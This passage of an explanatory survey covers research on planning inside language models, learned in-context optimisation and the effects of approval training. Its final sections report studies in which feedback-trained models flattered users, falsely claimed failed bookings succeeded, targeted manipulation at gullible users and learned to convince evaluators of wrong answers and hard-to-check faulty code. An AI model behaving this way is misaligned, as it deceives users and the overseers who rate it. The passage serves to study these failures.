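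This ability is inconsistent, though. On a Spanish version of the task, where the noun determines whether the article is "el" or "la", no model got "la" right more than 60% of the time, and interventions did little because few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models learn to plan separately for each common task and have no general planning mechanism.

Larger models form the plan more reliably. The two smallest models rarely had any active planning features. The 4B and 8B models had many more when they correctly chose "an" than when they failed to, and amplifying the few that were active in the failed cases often corrected the output. The 14B model had many in both cases, so its remaining mistakes probably arise later in the circuit.

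All of this concerns a plan that reaches one word past the next.

### Rhyming couplets and the "rabbit" finding

The best-known evidence for a longer plan comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts what Lindsey's team found inside the model. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model was much more likely to end with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme.

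The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" suggests that the planned ending shaped the words before it. But the evidence is a small number of examples from one closed model, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3, using 985 first lines on topics from animals to immortality. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuit usually showed little sign of a plan when the second line began. Features that mark an approaching line ending became active well into that line. These directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where it had stored features for the sound of the rhyme, such as "-ayed". The model then retrieved that sound and picked a word to match.

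To test forward planning, the researchers suppressed the stored rhyme features and added those from a different couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given how often they rhyme at all. The words in the middle of the line also changed more than random variation in the models' writing would explain.

But those changed words didn't prepare for the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word off both the original second line and the altered one, then had the model finish each while they were still steering it toward the new rhyme. If the altered line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have done better with it. It did about equally well with both. The larger models did slightly better with the altered line, but none showed strong backward planning.

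A few of the 14B model's couplets contained something closer to a plan. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers amplified such features in fragments of children's stories, the model sometimes built a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the amplified feature's word, made sense and had earlier wording adapted to that word.

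In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It wrote, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes, but features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Other features responded to sounds like "et" or to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". The researchers' working explanation is that these cues combined at the last moment to produce "habit".

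Some of the difference between Claude and the open models is probably real, because Gemma improvised on the same prompt for which Claude planned. Greater capability is one plausible reason, and the kind of plan may also matter. A planned word like "rabbit" gives a writer something to build toward, such as a comparison with a hungry animal, whereas the sound "-ayed" suggests very little about the rest of the line.

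Hanna and Ameisen also suggest that training may be a cause. During next-token prediction, the network receives the real text up to each point. Even if it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it, so the network can predict "accountant" without having planned for it. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its own bad lead-ups, so this training may favor planning more strongly, but nobody has shown that this explains the rabbit example.

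The methods also differ. Lindsey's team presented a few persuasive cases, while the Qwen-3 results are averages over many couplets, so Claude might also plan in only some of its poems. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search missed a fair number of rhyme features, which could have left part of a plan untouched.

### Does every model plan its rhymes?

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights and describe implicit planning as universal among them, a much bolder conclusion than Hanna and Ameisen's.

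Their method is simpler and needs no transcoders. They averaged a model's activations over first lines that share one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhyme without steering. Without steering, one couplet from Gemma2 9B ended "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the model was steered toward "-ight", that line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

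To test for backward planning, researchers removed the final word from second lines that a model had written and hid the first lines. The model then had to supply a last word with no sign that the line belonged to a poem. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

The steering result is weak evidence that the model plans ahead. Adding "-ight" to the last word of the first line changes what the model has to rhyme with. A model that looks back for the rhyme only when it needs one would respond the same way, and Qwen-3's circuit works much like that.

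The second test is better because only the line itself can help the model guess the ending. But the line's subject may suggest the last word regardless of the rhyme. For example, a first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which would then suggest "light" as its last word. Maar and colleagues partly address this by comparing second lines that follow the same first line but are steered differently. However, the average difference between two sets of lines may reflect some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

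The two studies may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished each line, which could have hidden a small benefit from the lead-up. Maar and colleagues removed everything except the lead-up and tested only whether it helped more than chance. A slight bias toward words that suit the rhyme would fit both results, but that involves much less planning than choosing "rabbit" and writing a line to reach it.

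### Where the rhyme sits

If a model chooses a rhyme before it starts the second line, it should already be using information about that rhyme at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly did better than ones trained on the first word of the second line. The advantage grew with model size in all three families, rising in Gemma-3 from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion. These results alone do not establish that large models plan their rhymes at the line break.

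The researchers then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, the first line might end in "a sudden sense of fright" in one run and "a sudden sense of fear" in the other. If copying the activations at one position from the "fear" run into the "fright" run makes the second line end with a word like "appear", the model was using the rhyme information at that position.

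Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Up to about layer 30 of its 62 layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word of the first line. After that, it depended on those at the line break, where patching layer 33 changed the rhyme 63% of the time. In the other 13 models, patching every layer at the line break changed the rhyme in 0% to 7% of attempts. Their rhymes still depended on the last word of the first line, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break in several of these models.

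In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the move to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position to another. Copying what these five heads carried from the rhyme word changed the rhyme 57% of the time, nine-tenths of the full effect. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect. Patching in zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence also failed to produce the new rhyme.

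Size alone doesn't explain the exception, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large and showed no such move. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% has a wide margin of error, from 48% to 78%. Gemma-3-27B has a representation in the right place for a plan, but the experiment tested only which rhyme the model reached. It didn't test whether the words in between prepared for that rhyme, so the second of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions remains untested.

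### How far ahead the information reaches

Researchers have looked for learned look-ahead in game-playing networks as well as in language models. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the chess network Leela Chess Zero. According to Nainani and colleagues, Jenner's team detected representations of the best moves up to three ply ahead, where a ply is one player's move. Chess suits this research because a good move often depends on a specific later one.

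A model usually has less reason to look far ahead in ordinary text. When Ma and Rui trained probes on general web text and other documents, the probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used probes to predict upcoming tokens in a model's chain of thought, counting a prediction as correct if the token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell over the next eight tokens, especially on questions that depend on factual knowledge. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular structure, such as determining whether a count is odd or even. Those are also the tasks where a probe could most easily compute the continuation itself, as with 0, 2, 4, 6.

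*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports the same sharp decline with distance when Llama and Qwen models generate random samples. But as the context filled up, future tokens became far more predictable from the activations, with the share of variation explained reaching nearly 0.8 in Llama and almost 1.0 in Qwen. The paper attributes this partly to the model settling into a pattern as its context grows, so a high score late in a long output may reflect that pattern more than planning ahead.

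Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, looked for plans at the scale of paragraphs. They define planning as the presence of decodable information about future text, a definition that Hanna and Ameisen reject. Pochinkov's team took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B at the blank line between two paragraphs, inserted them into an otherwise empty context, and let the model write. The text it wrote had a similarity of 0.43 to the real next paragraph, against 0.20 when the model had no information and 0.82 when it could reread the whole text. A trained decoder reached 0.55. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50, so the activations held roughly five tokens' worth of information about what came next. Outlines of a whole document were harder to recover, apart from the general subject.

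Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at where in the network this information is held. They had a model write one paragraph about cleaning a house and then another about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They mixed the activations from the two versions layer by layer and found that layers 25 to 35 of 42 most influenced the second paragraph. In a separate experiment with Gemma-2-9B, text generated from the activations just before the paragraph break had a similarity of only 0.12 to the coming topic, compared with 0.48 at the break itself.

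In the house-cleaning test, the user's prompt had already named the second topic, so Gemma only had to retrieve that instruction when it reached the topic, without inventing a plan. The timing result still suggests that Gemma represented little of the next paragraph while writing the current one.

The exception to these short horizons is the path-finding task in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, where small networks had to find a route through a graph. On short routes, the network's state before the first step contained more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as it might if the network worked backwards from the goal. The state also contained more information about a correct route that the network didn't take than about a dead end, 7.6 times as much on short routes and 1.45 times as much on long ones.

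The researchers compared ordinary training with training that predicts several tokens at once, which might encourage planning. Accuracy on long routes rose from 60% to 85%, but the measures of planning showed no consistent difference. These measures are only correlations.

### Plans in code, and the effect of instruction training

Programs are a more practical test than poems, because an early choice can commit the programmer to a later one. Nainani and colleagues looked for features in Gemma-2-2B that promote a later token. They said the model was planning if suppressing such a feature changed the next token and at least one token between it and the later one, and made the later token disappear.

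In one task, the model had to sort pairs of subjects and marks by the mark, the second item in each pair, which Python numbers 1. The model wrote a comma to make room for the sorting rule, and a feature promoting "1" was already active before it did. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the "1" never appeared and the program failed its tests.

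Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They set aside ambiguous cases as "can't say". In some, the supposed target was already in the prompt, so the model might have been copying it. In others, suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense. This result meets all three requirements, since the next tokens change and the later one disappears, but the intervention may only have broken the model.

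Most of the models in these studies had been through instruction training as well as next-token prediction. Finding a plan in them therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction produced it. Three studies included base models:

- Nainani and colleagues gave the same 24 tasks to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. Its circuits still contained plans, some of them bad. On one formula it planned for the correct "2" and also for a wrong minus sign, and suppressing the minus sign produced the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction training refines plans that already exist. The comparison favours the instruction-trained model, however, because they had chosen tasks that it could solve.
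- Hanna and Ameisen found that the base Qwen-3 models were slightly better at "a" and "an" than the instruction-trained ones, and much worse at "is" and "are". They suspect that the difference comes from the data, since the first task resembles ordinary text and the second involves arithmetic, which instruction training emphasises. This was a comparison of performance, so it doesn't establish that both versions use the same circuit.
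- Maar and colleagues tested base versions of nearly all their models. These rhymed less well than the instruction-trained versions, but their lines also passed the last-word test more often than chance.

Next-token prediction therefore seems to be enough for some short-range planning. None of the models tested here is close to the current frontier, and the trend with size is a reason to repeat the tests on larger models.

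### What each kind of evidence permits

The table runs from weak evidence to strong. Each row adds a check to the one before.

| Evidence | False positive it still permits |
|---|---|
| The output is coherent, and its early words suit its later ones | The model wrote the early words without a plan and chose later ones to fit |
| A probe predicts a later word from the activations | The information is present but unused, or the probe works out the continuation itself |
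| Changing the representation changes the later word | The model stores a cue, such as a rhyme sound, and looks it up only at the end |
| The words in between change as well | The intervention disrupted the text without making it lead anywhere |
| The changed words suit the new target, and random features don't have this effect | The feature favours the earlier word directly, or carries the subject matter along with the target |
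| The effect shrinks when the model's other features are frozen | The model has stored the whole phrase as a unit |

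## Learning algorithms that form inside predictors, and layers built to run them

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given three English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will usually translate a fourth, although its weights don't change while it reads. One explanation is that next-token prediction trains the network to run a small learning algorithm of its own, which fits a simple model to the text so far and uses it to predict what comes next. Such a network would be a learned optimiser, a kind of system for whose existence Hubinger and colleagues had only theoretical arguments.

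### One gradient step gives the formula for attention

Suppose a network reads a sequence of numbers in which each is the previous one times a fixed multiplier. The multiplier differs between sequences, so the network has to infer it from the numbers. It could look for the multiplier $w$ that makes the squared error of predicting each number from the one before as small as possible:

$$L_t(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}(x_{i+1} - w\,x_i)^2$$

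The slope of this error is $-\sum_i (x_{i+1} - w\,x_i)\,x_i$, which at $w = 0$ is just $-\sum_i x_{i+1}x_i$. Gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope by some step size $\eta$, so one step from zero gives $w = \eta\sum_i x_{i+1}x_i$. Multiplying by the latest number, $x_t$, gives the prediction:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = w\,x_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \eta\,x_{i+1}\,(x_i\,x_t)$$

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position, then adds up the *values* at those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. Linear attention, a simplified version, uses the product of key and query as the weight, so the output is $\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\,q_t)$. If the key is $x_i$, the value is $\eta\,x_{i+1}$ and the query is $x_t$, the two formulas are identical.

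For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the products of successive numbers are 2 and 8, which sum to 10. Multiplying this sum by a step size of 0.2 gives a multiplier of 2, so the predicted next number is 2 × 4 = 8. The attention layer gets the same answer without computing the multiplier separately. Its query is 4. The key 1 has a weight of 4 and a value of 0.4, which contributes 1.6, and the key 2 has a weight of 8 and a value of 0.8, which contributes 6.4, for a total of 8.

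The prediction depends heavily on the step size. A step of 0.1 gives a multiplier of 1 and predicts 4. A step of 0.2 isn't right for every sequence that doubles. On 2, 4, 8, the products sum to 40, so the multiplier is 8 and the prediction is 64 instead of 16.

If each item is a list of numbers, $w$ becomes a matrix and the derivation works the same way. In practice, the key and its value come from neighbouring items, so an earlier layer must first bring the two together at one position.

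### Looking for the algorithm in trained transformers

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, tested whether training produces this algorithm. They trained transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the basic task, each item was a list of numbers, and the next item was made by multiplying it by a random matrix and adding some noise. Each sequence used a new matrix, so a network couldn't do well by memorising one.

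The researchers started with a single layer of linear attention whose inputs already paired each item with the one before. After training, its weights had almost exactly the pattern needed to perform one step of gradient descent, and its loss matched that of one step with the best step size and starting point. The evidence is unusually direct because the researchers could read the algorithm off the weights. In a six-layer model, they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy.

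Standard transformers are harder to interpret because they have other nonlinear parts and use softmax attention, which turns the weights into positive shares that sum to one and can focus sharply on a single position. In these networks, the first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current position, as the derivation requires. The researchers then replaced later softmax layers, one at a time, with linear ones trained to imitate them. When each item was a long enough list, the loss barely changed.

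That swap counts against a rival explanation, the *induction head*, a two-layer circuit that finds earlier items resembling the current one and predicts whatever followed them. Induction heads need sharply focused attention, which linear attention does not provide.

Transformers with three and seven layers also improved over the course of a sequence almost exactly as three and seven steps of a multi-step version of the algorithm did. The researchers tuned that algorithm for its own accuracy, not to imitate the transformers, which makes the match more impressive. But two different methods can be equally accurate, so the evidence that the full transformers run the algorithm is weaker than the evidence that the single layer does.

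The trained networks could also solve a task they had never seen. Von Oswald's team gave them a series of inputs, each followed by its label, with the same matrix linking every input to its label. Predictions got worse at first, then improved as the examples accumulated. The networks had learned to predict every item from the one before, so they also predicted each new input from the previous label, even though the two were unrelated. Putting a specially trained separator token between the examples helped considerably.

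### What the internal objective is

The objective in these networks is a prediction error. It ranks multipliers by how well they fit numbers the network has already read. It doesn't rank future events, so a network that forecast house prices this way would have no preference for high prices. The fitted multiplier lasts only as long as the context it came from.

Von Oswald and colleagues present their result as a toy model of the theory in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. It supports one part of that theory, that ordinary training can produce an optimisation procedure nobody wrote. But a single gradient step is a very limited kind of search, since it computes one multiplier and never compares it with another. The mistake with the labels is a mild example of an internal objective that no longer fits the task. It gives no evidence that a network would try to protect that objective from further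 training.

### When training reaches the algorithm

Even if some set of weights would make a model run gradient descent, training might not find it. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) worked out when training does find such weights for one layer of linear attention. Each of their sequences is a series of lists of numbers, and each entry in a list is multiplied by its own fixed complex number to produce the next list. These multipliers have size 1, so an entry can rotate or change sign but keeps its size.

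They proved that training converges to a model that takes one gradient step starting from zero, if the first item meets a statistical condition. Independent entries that average zero, such as draws from a bell curve, satisfy this condition. The proof also assumes that the weights start in a simple diagonal pattern, though simulations with random starting weights gave the same test results.

Finding the algorithm doesn't guarantee good predictions. When the first item comes from a bell curve, the predictions average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the context. The reason is the same one that made 2, 4, 8 go wrong. An entry of size $|x|$ needs a step of $1/x^2$ (after averaging over the context), but the layer has to use one step size for every sequence. With long training sequences, training settles on

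$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the bell curve. Large entries dominate the squared error, and they need small steps. An entry of typical size, with $x^2 = \sigma^2$, therefore gets a fifth of the step it needs. If every sequence instead starts with a single nonzero entry of the same size, one step size suits them all and the layer learns to predict correctly.

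Training does not always produce a layer that runs plain gradient descent. Zheng and colleagues proved that it doesn't when every sequence starts with a list of ones, and their simulations suggest that the layer instead learns a variant that rescales the inputs first. The same architecture and loss can thus produce different algorithms depending on the data. The theorem covers only one linear layer, so it doesn't guarantee the same result in a full language model.

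### Building the algorithm in

If transformers approximate this fit with several layers, a layer that computes it exactly should do better. Von Oswald and colleagues built one, partly to test their hypothesis, and called it the mesa-layer. For single numbers, it computes

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_{i+1}x_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that keeps $w$ from becoming too large. Ignoring $c$, the multiplier is 10/5 = 2 for the sequence 1, 2, 4 and 40/20 = 2 for 2, 4, 8, so the layer no longer depends on a lucky step size. On the artificial tasks, a network with one ordinary attention layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed standard transformers with seven.

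The original layer had to process a sequence one item at a time, which wastes the parallel hardware that developers use for training. It also couldn't learn to forget old items. At 400 million weights, it was about ten times slower to train than its successor, and its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was about 23% worse.

That successor, MesaNet (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), fits the model at every position in parallel with the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve systems of equations by repeated improvement. It also adds a forget gate, which gradually reduces the influence of older items. Like other recurrent models, MesaNet summarises the past in a memory of fixed size, whereas a transformer has to keep every earlier token available.

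The team trained models with up to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens of text, changing only the layer that combines information across positions. MesaNet roughly matched the transformer's average perplexity and did better than the earlier recurrent models. Its predictions were better than the transformer's near the start of a text and worse later. On tests of finding information in the prompt, MesaNet scored 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for the best earlier recurrent model and 52.3% for the transformer. When unscrambling words after 100 examples, it scored 10.1% and the transformer scored 7.0%.

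The main drawback is that the model needs more computation to run. The standard version used 30 solver steps at each position, but stopping once the answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about 9 with no loss in performance.

MesaNet deliberately builds in part of an algorithm that had formed in predictors by accident. Its designers chose the solver and the kind of error it reduces, but training still determines the keys and values, and therefore what each layer fits. Someone inspecting MesaNet knows where the fitting happens, but would still have to find out what the fitted quantities represent.

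### Do such layers really learn?

A related family of layers contains a small network and adjusts it by gradient descent while processing input. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) dispute the usual view that these adjustments make the network memorise which value belongs to which key.

If memorising were what made the layers useful, better memorising should improve the models' output. Liu's team gave trained models extra gradient steps, which reduced the memorising error but made the output worse. This result is weak evidence on its own, because the models had learned to work with a certain number of steps and any change might hurt. MesaNet also got worse when its developers ran it with fewer steps than usual.

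The second experiment is much harder to explain away. The researchers trained new models from scratch with the updates reversed, so that each update *increased* the memorising error. The language model's perplexity was 16.19, slightly better than the normal version's 16.43.

The sequence 1, 2, 4 shows how this is possible. Going up the slope from zero gives a multiplier of −2, but the multiplier is 2 again if training also flips the sign of the stored values. Liu and colleagues prove that a broad class of these layers, including ones with several internal layers, can be rewritten as a form of linear attention. On this view, the updates mix past information, and the error they supposedly reduce explains little.

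They tested two designs but not MesaNet, which solves for the best fit instead of taking one gradient step. But their objection also applies to the derivation above. If one gradient step and linear attention are the same formula, finding that formula in a network doesn't establish that the network is optimising anything. The stronger evidence is that predictions improve over successive layers as they would under repeated optimisation.

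### Language models trained on real text

A network can hardly predict the artificial sequences without estimating a matrix. Ordinary text doesn't require this, and a language model could instead use the examples in a prompt to recognise a task it already knows. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which replacing the examples' labels with random ones did not dramatically reduce performance. This suggests that the model was recognising the task, because a model that fitted itself to the labels should have done much worse. The paper still treats implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis.

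Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that much of the evidence concerns the wrong question. It shows that some transformer weights can run gradient descent, which doesn't mean that training on natural text produces them. They give several reasons for doubt about Meta's LLaMA-7B:

- Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's answers depended heavily on the order of the examples. They varied more than those of versions trained on the examples with common variants of gradient descent.
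- The known constructions need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros. LLaMA's are far less sparse.
- The researchers put a few examples in the prompt, then separately trained the model's weights on the same examples. The two methods favoured noticeably different next words. Reordering the examples in the prompt made less difference.

The sparsity argument is the weakest of these, because a network could run the same computation with its activations arranged differently, and the matrices would then not be sparse. The third comparison is also incomplete. The internal algorithm would adjust a small model hidden in the activations, whereas Shen and colleagues adjusted either all the real weights or one layer's value matrix, and they acknowledge that they couldn't search every possible part of the network. Their evidence is strong against an exact equivalence, but it doesn't rule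 out something like gradient descent on certain tasks. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) still describes the question as under debate. It reports that models trained on web text combine general pattern-matching with a dependence on the statistics of the patterns, which fits neither pure recall nor a fully general algorithm.

Transformers can also learn from context by methods other than gradient descent. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, where the chance of each symbol depended only on the one before. A rule drawn from a fixed set determined these chances for each sequence. When the set was small, the network memorised every rule and used the sequence to identify which one applied. When the set was large, the network formed an induction head that in effect counted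 which symbols had followed the current one, a method that also worked on rules that were not in its training data.

For a range of intermediate set sizes, the network first learned to count and later switched to memorising. Someone who examined only an early checkpoint would find a general learning algorithm that the finished network no longer used.

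## What approval ratings teach a model about the people who rate it

During next-word prediction, a model learns about people from text that its predictions don't change. In approval training, its score depends on how a rater reacts to its output, and raters make mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern, a model that has learned the pattern can score higher than one that only does the task. A common result is *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

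### How raters' mistakes earn approval

Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used a camera to judge whether a claw had grabbed a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and people rewarded it. The system could have found this position by trial and error, without any representation of the people watching.

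The same thing can happen with written answers. Suppose a model is right a fraction $a$ of the time, and raters approve every right answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is

$$a + (1-a)f$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$, raters approve 76% of answers. If the wrong answers become more convincing and $f$ rises to 0.65, approval reaches 86% with no gain in accuracy. To reach 86% with $f$ still at 0.4, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 60% to about 77%, which may be much harder. More convincing errors also reduce the approval gained from improving accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 points of approval when $f$ is 0.4, but only 0.35 when $f$ is 0.65.

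One persuasive style may be enough if all raters share the same weakness. If their weaknesses differ, a model can get higher ratings by telling raters apart. Suppose encouraging a bad plan raises ratings by 3 points among 2% of users and lowers them by 3 points among everyone else. A model that encourages everyone loses 2.88 points on average, while a model that encourages only the 2% gains 0.06. To get this small gain, the model has to recognise those users.

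Punishing bad behaviour doesn't necessarily help. Ngo and colleagues point out that supervisors can penalise only what they catch, so the penalties also favour misbehaviour that is harder to see.

### What the drift penalty prevents

The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits some of this, because a reply that the reference model rarely gives needs a much higher reward to become common. Suppose the penalty's strength, $\beta$, is 0.5 and a flattering reply scores one point more than the alternatives. If the reference model gives that reply 10% of the time, the trained model gives it 45% of the time. If a string of nonsense has the same advantage but a reference probability of one in a million, its probability after training is still below one in 100,000. The nonsense would need an advantage of about 7 points to become as likely as all other replies combined.

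The penalty works well against strange text that exploits a flaw in the reward model. It protects much less against flattery or a confident tone, because people often write that way and the reference model already does too. It also discourages unusual replies just as strongly when they are unusually accurate.

The penalty on drift also doesn't protect a small group of users. The objective averages both the reward and the penalty over all prompts, so if only 2% of users respond well to manipulation, that group's contributions to both averages shrink by the same factor. The best-scoring way to treat those users is therefore the same as if everyone were like them. A drift of 3 units on their prompts and none elsewhere averages out at 0.06, which an engineer who watches only the average could easily overlook.

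### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a model on its users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training, and used four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style chats, a user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft.
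- In booking chats, the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- In advice chats, a user is undecided about something risky, such as taking up smoking.
- In political chats, the user's question gives away their opinion.

Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to make the first kind more likely and the second less likely, collected new conversations, and repeated the process. They set their training method's own version of $\beta$ to 0.1 (the method is called KTO). Harmful behaviour still appeared, but testing a single setting doesn't show what a stronger penalty would do.

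At first the simulated users all rewarded bad behaviour, and the model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medication from her workplace was a clever plan. It also claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and left the drawbacks out of its advice about risky choices. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, shifted toward the same kinds of behaviour.

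Real therapy users wouldn't all reward encouragement of a harmful habit, so the researchers then mixed two groups. "Gameable" users rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users preferred sound advice, and their notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else properly.

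The word "gullible" might have made this too easy, so the researchers tried other clues, with the two groups equally large:

- In one version, the only difference was a favourite colour. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the red group faster than it had learned to target the gullible one, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made a safety-trained model more careful.
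- In another, the notes were gone and the opening messages gave little away. The model struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble after two.
- In a third, both groups opened with identical messages, so only the later conversation could distinguish them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

Williams and colleagues also gave one of the trained models a scratchpad to reason in before replying, which it had not had in training. They showed it the same user twice, once with gullible traits and once with independent ones. In its reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning*. The model often wrote that it was willing to deceive people for their own benefit, and very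 occasionally gave a harmful motive without claiming that it would help the user. The researchers caution that a written chain of thought may not reflect the computation behind the answer, so the scratchpad doesn't establish that the model had a strategy.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour did poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm in therapy chats, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly best: a general instruction, a written list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. In therapy and political chats, the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained. In booking chats, it stopped lying but learned to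 talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they should travel in such bad weather. The filter missed much of this even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking error and that hiding it was deceptive.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change in the trained models. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the scores were no worse than before training. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not remove the harm. A language-model judge could recognise the overt cases, but only from conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester may not have.

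All the users in this study were simulated, and the booking tool failed every time, which a real one wouldn't. The result shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real customers. A model also has less opportunity to target paid raters, because it usually has no information about the individual who will score it and so can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share.

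### Convincing evaluators of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for such shared weaknesses in real people. Their models either answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and argued for each answer, or wrote short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After approval training, evaluators approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose sharply.

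| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model fitted to judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, scored on the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

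The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote. A probe that was nearly perfect at spotting faulty code from a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on these programs. When Wen's team rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often.

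In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute the study's description of its training as standard practice. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories. Neither the model nor its grader could usually tell which answer was right, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged the model to write dense programs.

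Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They attribute the original result to the missing text. But when they used the shortened stories with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and the original pattern did not return, so the change of model or prompting must also have mattered.

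Wen's team replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is a fair point about hurried raters, but it doesn't make it typical to train on unanswerable questions. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so the false-positive rates still describe how people judged those particular models, but they are a poor estimate of what approval training does when the model and the grader can both read the question properly.

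### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

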